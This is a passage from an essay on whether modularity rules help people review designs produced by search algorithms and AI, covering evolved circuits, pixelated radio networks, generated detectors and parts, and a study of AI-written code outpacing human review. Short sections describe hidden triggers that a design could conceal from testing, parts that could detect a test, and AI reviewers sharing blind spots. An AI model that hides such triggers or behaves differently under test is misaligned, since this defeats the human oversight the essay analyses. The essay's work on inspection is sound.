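The circuit's performance also depended on temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. He did not test the circuit on a second chip, but when he loaded it onto another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population, however, scored within 0.1% of perfect in that region.

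Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need much more silicon, but he did not measure a human design, so his result gives no figure for the modularity penalty. It does show that an unrestricted search can find designs that ordinary analysis cannot explain. A modular circuit with a clock could do the same job with a few extra parts and would probably tolerate a wider range of temperatures.

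His explanation of why engineers don't design this way is also a good summary of the case for modules. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not calculate what the system would do. The algorithm did not need to calculate this because it measured every candidate on the chip.

### Radio circuits made of pixels

In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, a Princeton-led team including Emir Ali Karahan and Kaushik Sengupta designed the metal patterns that guide and filter high-frequency signals on wireless chips. Engineers normally choose from a few standard shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust the dimensions. The team instead divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

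To search so many patterns, the team trained a neural network to predict how each would behave, which takes far less time than a full electromagnetic simulation. The method produced designs in minutes, and the team built and measured examples, including an amplifier that works over a wide range of frequencies. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that people cannot really understand them and that human designers still have to correct some of the system's mistakes.

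However, the amplifier as a whole still has a familiar architecture of transistors joined by metal networks. The generator changed only the shape of the networks, and the gain over standard shapes came from a better search for designs of this one kind of part. Each network is highly integral inside, because changing one square can alter the signals everywhere else in it, but an engineer can still treat it as a single component with a few connections.

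*Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a similar method that stays even closer to existing practice. The researchers chose one family of patterned surfaces for controlling radio waves, then used a trained network to search for the best circuit settings within that family. They made three surfaces, each intended to outperform published designs. One was a filter designed with a bandwidth of 54%, meaning that the width of the frequency band it passes is about half the band's central frequency. Because people had already fixed the architecture, any improvement would come from better search within it.

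### Gravitational-wave detectors

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari gave an algorithm more freedom to change the architecture. Existing detectors such as LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, split a laser beam, send the halves along two perpendicular arms 4 km long, and recombine them. A passing gravitational wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms. The algorithm started with a large grid of possible lasers, mirrors and beam splitters and could adjust them all to make the simulated detector more sensitive.

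More than 50 new detector designs outperformed a planned successor to LIGO in simulation. Specialists had spent years on that successor, so it is a strong baseline. Nobody has built any of the new designs, so the gains will hold only if the simulation included every important source of noise.

People could explain some of the results with a lot of work. Rana Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the first outputs were an incomprehensible mess. After months of simplifying one design, his team found that the design sent the light around an extra 3-km ring before measuring it. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in a detector. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its designers had known of the trick.

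The gain in this case came from a new architecture made of ordinary parts. A technician could remove a mirror from the ring to measure or replace it, but an inspector could not work out the detector's sensitivity from the mirrors one at a time, because the light passes through all of them and each affects what the others contribute.

### Merged parts and a rocket engine

Companies often present the merging of mechanical parts as the main success of automated design. In 2018, General Motors and the software company Autodesk redesigned an eight-piece bracket that secures a car seat and its belt. Their program proposed more than 150 alternatives, and they chose a single 3D-printed piece that they described as 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original.

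This comparison changes several things at once. The single-piece bracket had a new shape, a new manufacturing process and no joints, while the old one came from ordinary engineering practice. A bracket in two bolted pieces designed by the same program might have achieved most of the saving. The single-piece bracket looks strange, but it is easier to understand than a pixelated radio circuit because the stress calculation that produced its shape also gives the load in each strut.

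Airbus and Autodesk showed in 2016 that a large weight saving does not require fewer parts. They used an algorithm to design a partition between an aircraft's cabin and galley, and reported that it was 45%, or about 30 kg, lighter than the existing one. The prototype had more than 100 printed pieces. It had to attach to the aircraft at the same points as the old partition, so the rest of the cabin could stay the same.

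In June 2024, LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, test-fired a rocket engine whose shape its software had generated. The engine was a single piece of printed copper with cooling channels in its walls, and it produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. According to the company, it worked at the first attempt. The engine's wall is an example of function sharing because it both contains the burning gas and carries the fuel that cools the wall, but engineers have designed rocket engines with cooled walls of this kind for decades.

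The company did not build a conventional engine to the same specification, so the test does not show whether the software improved performance. It does show that engineers can understand a generated design. LEAP 71's software applies rules that engineers wrote, so they can trace the width of a cooling channel back to the rule and calculation that set it. Software of this kind can produce an integral part whose dimensions a reviewer can check one by one, which is part of the purpose of a modularity rule.

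### The penalty for repeating modules

Structural engineers have measured more precisely how much a generator loses under restrictions. The truss calculation described earlier gave a penalty of only 1.3% for one small structure. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (Tyburec, Doškář and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to solid material. The first structure was a beam resting on its two bottom corners, with a load at the middle of its top edge. The researchers divided it into 384 squares (32 × 12) and let the computer fill 40% of the area with material in any shape.

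Two squares can sit side by side only if their touching edges are the same kind, as with dominoes. The researchers varied the number of edge kinds from one to four in each direction, which determined how many different modules a design could use. Lower compliance means a stiffer beam.

| Kinds of edge | Kinds of module | Compliance | Increase in compliance | Increase in peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
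| **1** | 1 | 56.91 | 175% | 24% |
| **2** | 12 | 49.15 | 138% | 52% |
| **3** | 29 | 31.24 | 51% | 17% |
| **4** | 46 | 29.09 | 41% | 21% |
| **No restriction** | – | 20.69 | – | – |

Going from one module to 12 helped much less than going from 12 to 29, and even with 46 modules the beam deflected 41% more under the same load. Peak stress did not fall steadily, because the search minimised compliance without accounting for stress. Tyburec and colleagues caution that this kind of search can stop at a design that is only locally optimal, so none of these figures is an exact measure of the penalty.

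The same restriction can stop a mechanism from working. The researchers also designed a force inverter, a flexible sheet that turns a push on one side into a pull on the other. With one kind of module, the output did not move, and they believe no working design exists under those conditions. With 11 kinds, it moved 31% as far as in the unrestricted design, and with 26 kinds, 74% as far.

Part of any such penalty comes from imperfect search. In the earlier truss study, Tyburec and colleagues checked every arrangement of the 16 blocks. The best was 1.3% worse than the unrestricted truss, and the average was 74% worse. When they instead ran a genetic algorithm 50 times, its final designs were 8.9% worse on average. With 96 smaller squares, the average run ended 34% worse and the best run 17% worse, so running the algorithm only once would typically have doubled the measured penalty. A stronger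 generator would make a modularity rule look less harmful, because the restricted problem was harder to search, while the computer could already solve the unrestricted truss exactly.

### Why identical modules waste material

Emergency and military bridges show why repetition has a cost. Crews build many of them from identical rectangular panels, which go up quickly but put material where the bridge doesn't need it. If the load is evenly spread, the bending at a fraction *x* of the way across is

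4*x*(1 − *x*)

times the bending at the middle. In a bridge of constant depth, the long members along the top and bottom need a thickness in proportion to the bending. Their average thickness could therefore be

∫₀¹ 4*x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 2/3

of the thickness at the middle. If every panel is the same, every panel has to be strong enough for the middle, and those members contain 50% more material than necessary.

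Using a second, lighter kind of panel for the first and last sixths of the bridge greatly reduces the excess, to 28%, the lowest possible with two kinds. With three kinds, it falls to 19%. Each further kind saves less, so a manufacturer might reasonably stop at two or three.

*Conceptual Design of Modular Bridges Including Layout Optimization and Component Reusability* (2017) applied structural optimisation to modular bridges. It found that using the same modules in several different bridges saved construction effort but used material less efficiently, and that changing the configuration of the modules could produce better designs. Tugilimana, Thrall and colleagues (2017) instead let the computer rotate a single module as well as choose its internal layout. Rotation gives the computer more designs to choose from without adding a new part to manufacture or inspect. This reduces the performance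 loss from repeating modules but does not eliminate it. Tugilimana's doctoral thesis (2018) describes how performance deteriorates when a structure contains many identical modules.

### Repetition and independence

The penalties in these structural studies come from repeating modules and would disappear if every module could be different. Tyburec and colleagues state that a design with as many module types as positions is equivalent to an unrestricted one. In their model, the joints weigh nothing and a bar keeps the same thickness where it crosses from one square to the next, so dividing the structure into squares adds no penalty by itself.

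A safety rule would have to require that modules be independent, and the modules in these studies are not independent in Ulrich's sense. If an engineer stiffens one block of a truss that has redundant bars, that block takes more of the load, and the forces in the other blocks change. The rule would not have to require repetition, although repetition helps reviewers, who could study 46 modules instead of 384. Some of the 46 are mirror images of each other, which reduces the work further.

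Independence has its own cost, which a small example can illustrate. Two supports of equal stiffness share a load of 1,000 newtons, so each has to hold 500. Suppose that a rule lets the owner replace either support with one of any stiffness. A much stiffer support would take nearly the whole load, so each has to be able to hold 1,000 newtons, twice as much as before. If the interface instead limits stiffness to within 20% of a standard value, the most that one support can carry is

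1,000 × 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 600 newtons,

and each needs to be only 20% stronger. The penalty for independence thus depends heavily on how tightly the interface limits each part. The structural studies do not measure it, and their figures could be either higher or lower than the penalty for a rule about inspection.

### More designs than people can review

A modularity rule helps only if someone inspects the modules. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how inspection changed at a software company whose engineers began to produce much more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull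 requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use had multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. By the end, the company labelled around 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

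The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives roughly these numbers:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human review with comments** | 39 | 65 |
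| **Human approval without comment** | 50 | 146 |
| **No human review** | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and almost all the additional work was approved without comment or went through without a human reviewer.

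The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the median is representative, each reviewer had 2 × 61/35 ≈ 3.5 times as many lines to review as before. A modularity rule would have had to make review about 3.5 times faster to maintain the old standard. The slider experiments found savings of that size for strongly coupled problems, but their participants were adjusting a design rather than looking for faults in one.

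The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures can miss defects, security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A hidden hazard would not show up until something triggered it, so these results offer a safety reviewer little reassurance.

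These gains in output come from one company with unlimited access to AI tools and many new programs, and the researchers regard them as an upper bound for the industry. Software is also unusually easy to produce and test. A gearbox company could triple the number of designs waiting for approval in the same way, but not the number of gearboxes it produces.

### How well AI-written code is structured

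AI-generated code would be easier to review if it were well divided. The research that He and colleagues summarise is mixed on how easy such code is to maintain. Some studies found that AI-generated code adds technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), that developers understand it less well, and that people or agents rewrite it more often soon afterwards. One study by several of the same researchers found that adopting the AI coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made them more complex in the long term. However, a controlled experiment found no loss of maintainability when other developers later worked on code that people had written with AI.

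These results suggest that the usual pressures on a coding agent, to pass the tests and finish the task, do not reliably produce code that suits a reviewer. None of them measures modularity directly. A program can become more complex because it does more, and code may change often because it is new.

Program structure may also have affected how much AI helped the company's developers. When they started using AI, their output rose by 44% in programs begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The parts of older programs tend to depend more on each other, which would make it harder for people and AI to change one part safely. But the newer programs also used more modern technology, and the researchers could not separate the effects of age and technology.

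### Testing the whole design

The simplest alternative to a modularity rule is to leave the design alone and test the finished product. This catches interactions that nobody thought to look for, including vibrations like the Saturn V's. If a product passes *n* independent tests without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or approximately *p* ≤ 3/*n*.

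If a design passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million such tests, which is feasible for a computer program but not for a rocket.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Thompson's circuit would have passed any number of tests at 31°C and still made errors on a hot day. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, and rewarding the circuits that worked on all of them. This would make a design more reliable but no easier to understand, and it would protect only against variations that the engineers thought to include.

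Testing is least effective against deliberate concealment. A chip could behave normally until it received one particular 64-bit number. An inspector who tried a billion of the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible numbers every second would need up to 585 years to find it. Dividing the chip into modules would help if it let the inspector see a comparator that none of the chip's stated functions needed.

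### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input, including the one that triggers a hidden function. But it establishes only the properties that engineers have managed to specify, as the wing-spar example showed. It also depends on a model of the parts, and an unrestricted generator may find designs that violate the model's assumptions.

A standard proof about a digital circuit assumes that each gate's output is 0 or 1 and depends only on the signals that reach it through wires. Under those assumptions, a valid proof could show that removing a cell with no wired path to the output would change nothing. Removing such a cell from Thompson's circuit stopped it from working properly, so the assumptions did not hold for the real chip.

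An engineer can prevent this by restricting the generator to designs for which the assumptions hold, such as by requiring a clock and allowing signals to change only between ticks. The design could otherwise be arbitrarily tangled. For digital logic, this restriction might reduce performance much less than requiring a separate module for every function. For machines, engineers rarely have a model of heat, wear and vibration that is complete enough to make a proof very useful.

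### Explanations and reviews by AI

AI systems could also explain designs to people or review them directly. The new gravitational-wave detectors offer some hope, since physicists eventually worked out a principle from a design that had made no sense to them. But experts took months to explain one arrangement of mirrors, and a reviewer with hundreds of designs to approve would have to rely on an AI system's explanation.

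A plausible explanation can be wrong, so it has to make predictions that people can check. For example, an engineer can check a system's claim that a certain strut carries no load by removing the strut and measuring the result. Thompson did a similar test when he fixed cells at constant values. Such tests can mislead, because each of the cells in the corner seemed useless when he fixed it alone. A reviewer would have to test combinations of claims as well as single ones, and would struggle most with designs where many small effects add up.

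Having several AI reviewers gives less protection than it appears to, because they repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of scientific papers. 81.8% of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers raised about half of the specific criticisms that the human panel did.

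The arithmetic of shared blind spots is the same for reviewing a paper as for reviewing an engine. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a hazard, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time if their misses are independent, but 50% of the time if they always miss the same hazards. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer left the panel nearly as varied as before, which suggests that a panel of humans and AI systems would be better than one of AI systems alone, though it would still need people with the time to take part.

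### An integral part behind a tested boundary

The remaining alternative is to let the generator make one part as integral as it likes, and to test that part thoroughly where it connects to everything else. Strictly speaking, this is a modularity rule with large modules. The Princeton radio networks suit it very well. Such a network is a piece of metal with a few connections, called ports, and it responds in proportion to the signal it receives. If it has *n* ports and transmits equally well in both directions, then

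*n*(*n* + 1)/2

complex numbers describe everything it does at its ports at a given frequency. A network with three ports needs six. An engineer can measure those six at each of 1,000 frequencies, compare the 6,000 results with the specification, and predict how the network will behave when it joins the rest of the circuit, without having any idea why the metal has that shape.

The measurement also accounts for back-loading, Whitney's main objection to modular machines, because it records how the network responds to whatever is connected to each port. Inspectors would have to separately measure the radio waves that reach neighbouring circuits through the air, the heat the network gives off, and any change in its behaviour at very high power. Thompson's isolated cells showed that an effect can cross a boundary where nobody has drawn a connection.

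The method is trustworthy for a metal network because the network has no memory, so it can't detect a test, track the days since its installation or respond differently after a particular signal. A processor, a motor controller or any other part that contains software can do all three. Measurements at the boundary of such a part cover only the histories that the inspector tries, so the inspector needs either a proof or a view of the inside. A turbine blade has no software, but each flight adds to its fatigue, so engineers can learn little about an old blade from tests on a new one unless they repeat the loading thousands of times.
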